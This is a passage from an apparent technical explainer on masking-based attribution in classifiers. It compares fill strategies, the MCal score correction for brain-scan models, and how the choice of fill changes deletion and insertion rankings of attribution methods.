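Replacing the least important half of the pixels with a constant colour lowered the score by 27 points, while replacing them with the weighted average lowered it by less than 4. Most of the 27-point drop therefore came from the constant colour itself. It is less clear why the network still scored 66.6% after the generator had replaced the most important half. Those pixels may have mattered less than the constant-colour result suggests, or the generator may have restored what they showed.

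ROAD's fill also leaves the pictures somewhat unnatural. Networks retrained on the pictures in the last row of the middle column scored 67.5%, so those pictures held information that the original network could not use. Skipping retraining seems safe for ranking attribution methods, but it can exaggerate how much a single cue matters.

The generator's fill was the hardest of the three to detect. The generator also took the most work, because the researchers had to train it and try many settings. It gave one dog new patterns on its body and produced visible faults when 90% of the picture was missing.

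Picard and colleagues describe a more basic fault in using a generator to fill the hidden area. Their example is the classifier that tells huskies from wolves by the snow. If the experimenter hides the snow, the generator fills the gap with more snow to match the husky and winter landscape that remain, so the classifier's answer stays the same and the snow looks irrelevant. If the experimenter hides the dog, the generator may fill that space with snow too, which adds to the cue.

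A generator is a practical version of the conditional draw, and it restores whatever the surroundings predict. It should work well for a tag on grass, unless its training data contained so many tagged horses that it learned to draw the tag. Checking a sample of the filled pictures is enough to catch a visible cue like this, but nobody could tell whether the generator had reproduced a subtle difference between cameras.

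### Correcting the model's output

Sridhar and colleagues leave both the masked picture and the network as they are, and correct the network's class scores afterwards. Their starting point was the brain scans on which black patches pushed a model's answers towards "healthy" while the tumour was still visible. The method, called MCal, takes the list of raw scores z and computes

R(z) = Wz + b,

where W is a grid of numbers and b a list of them. The researchers choose these numbers so that the corrected answer on a masked scan matches the model's own answer on the complete scan as often as possible.

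In a simplified example with two classes, a masked tumour scan gets a score of 2.0 for "healthy" and 1.5 for "tumour", so the model classifies it as "healthy". If masking typically raises the "healthy" score by about 1, the correction subtracts 1 from that score, and the classification changes to "tumour". A masked scan of a healthy brain that scores 3.5 for "healthy" and 0.5 for "tumour" would still be classified as "healthy" after the correction.

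The brain scan model has four classes, three types of tumour and no tumour, so the correction has only 20 numbers. Fitting it is a convex problem, so ordinary training can't get stuck in a poor solution, and it took at most five seconds in the researchers' timed runs. They recommend fitting a separate correction for each share of hidden patches, because the bias grows as more of the picture is hidden.

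#### Gains

Researchers tested MCal on eight medical datasets (three of images, two of exam questions and three of patient records). They compared it with using a different fill, retraining on masked inputs, changing the network's design, and two older ways of correcting scores. MCal often reduced missingness bias more than any of the alternatives. Retraining worked best on the brain scans, reducing the bias to 0.00067, where 0 means no shift. MCal didn't reduce accuracy on complete inputs.

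The comparison with retraining somewhat favours MCal, because MCal used a separate correction for each level of masking while a single retrained model covered all levels. When MCal used one correction for all levels, it usually did worse than retraining. The retrained model also sometimes overtook MCal in longer training runs on patient records.

LIME and SHAP explanations of the brain scan model also improved by one measure. When only the patches they ranked highest were visible, the model's confidence stayed closer to its original level. Part of this gain may be automatic, since the correction is designed to make the model's outputs on masked scans resemble those on complete scans, whichever patches are visible.

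#### Limits

MCal needs the model's raw scores, which companies that offer models over the internet don't always provide. It can also overfit when there are many classes. For the 1,000 classes of ImageNet, the full correction would have about a million parameters, so Sridhar and colleagues suggest a simpler version. Because MCal works only with the scores, it can't help if masking has made a tumour scan and a healthy one produce the same scores.

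Their experiments don't address a further difficulty with detecting shortcuts. If the model relies on a hospital tag and half of the random masks used to fit the correction cover that tag, the correction learns to undo some of the real effect of losing the tag, as well as the harm done by the black patches. An experimenter would still need to compare a mask over the tag with a control mask, applying the same correction to both. A good test would be to plant a tag and check whether the model's reliance on it can still be detected after the correction.

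### Whether rankings survive a change of fill

A ranking of features is more convincing if it doesn't depend on the fill. Researchers usually test rankings with two scores. For the deletion score, they hide pixels from most to least important and average the model's output as they go, so a good ranking gives a low score. For the insertion score, they start with an image that is all fill and restore the pixels in the same order, so a good ranking gives a high score.

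Picard and colleagues calculated deletion scores for more than 15 attribution methods on over 2,000 ImageNet pictures, and the ranking of the methods changed greatly with the fill. Insertion scores gave a more consistent ranking for the ResNet-50. But about 80% of the insertion score came from strange, heavily filled pictures, so the consistency may mostly reflect how the network handles such pictures. They also tested an earlier proposal, subtracting one score from the other, with 10 fills, but it did not solve the problem.

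Even in a very simple model, the way features are hidden can change which one looks more important. Suppose a model multiplies the first of two pixel values by 3 and adds the second, and the pixels have values of 0.2 and 0.9. Replacing a pixel with zero lowers the output by 0.6 for the first pixel and 0.9 for the second, so the second looks more important. Adding random noise between 0 and 1 to a pixel instead changes the output by an average of 1.5 for the first pixel and 0.5 for the second, so the first looks more important.

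For a linear model, replacing features with zero generally ranks them by weight times value, while adding noise ranks them by weight alone. Picard and colleagues use this to prove that different attribution methods do best under the two fills. In their proof for noise, they overlook that positive noise raises the output when the weight is positive. This reverses the best order for a deletion score, but the best order still depends on the fill.

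Researchers haven't settled on one fill. *For Those Who Believe in Faithfulness* (Møller, Ibragimov and Igel, 2026) follows the standard of using zeros for deletion and blur for insertion. Its method trains a network to produce maps that directly maximise deletion and insertion scores. The network could learn to exploit peculiarities of the fill, so a check with an unrelated fill is especially valuable.

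*READ* (2026) explains the decisions of video models and tests its maps in two ways. One replaces the hidden regions with the clip's average value, and the other removes their tokens, which shortens the input sequence. These methods have different side effects, so agreement between them is better evidence than agreement between, for example, masking with black squares and masking with grey ones.

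### Choosing a method

For a finished classifier, a sensible default is to delete patches if the model is a transformer, and otherwise to use at least two dissimilar fills, each with a control mask. If the fills give different results, an insertion test can help because it doesn't require hiding anything. For a game agent, a state intervention is usually better than any fill.

Retraining is the better choice for questions about the dataset, or about whether a model would do better without the cue.

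| Question | Suitable method | Main precaution |
|---|---|---|
| Does this model use the cue? | Hide the cue in the finished model's test inputs, and insert it where it doesn't belong | Use a control mask of the same size and shape, and more than one fill |
| Does the dataset contain a usable cue? | Train a new model on the cue alone, or with the required evidence hidden | Make sure that the mask's outline doesn't reveal the class |
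| Would a model do better without the cue? | Train one model with the cue hidden and one with it visible | Test both on data where the cue is missing or misleading, and repeat the training several times |
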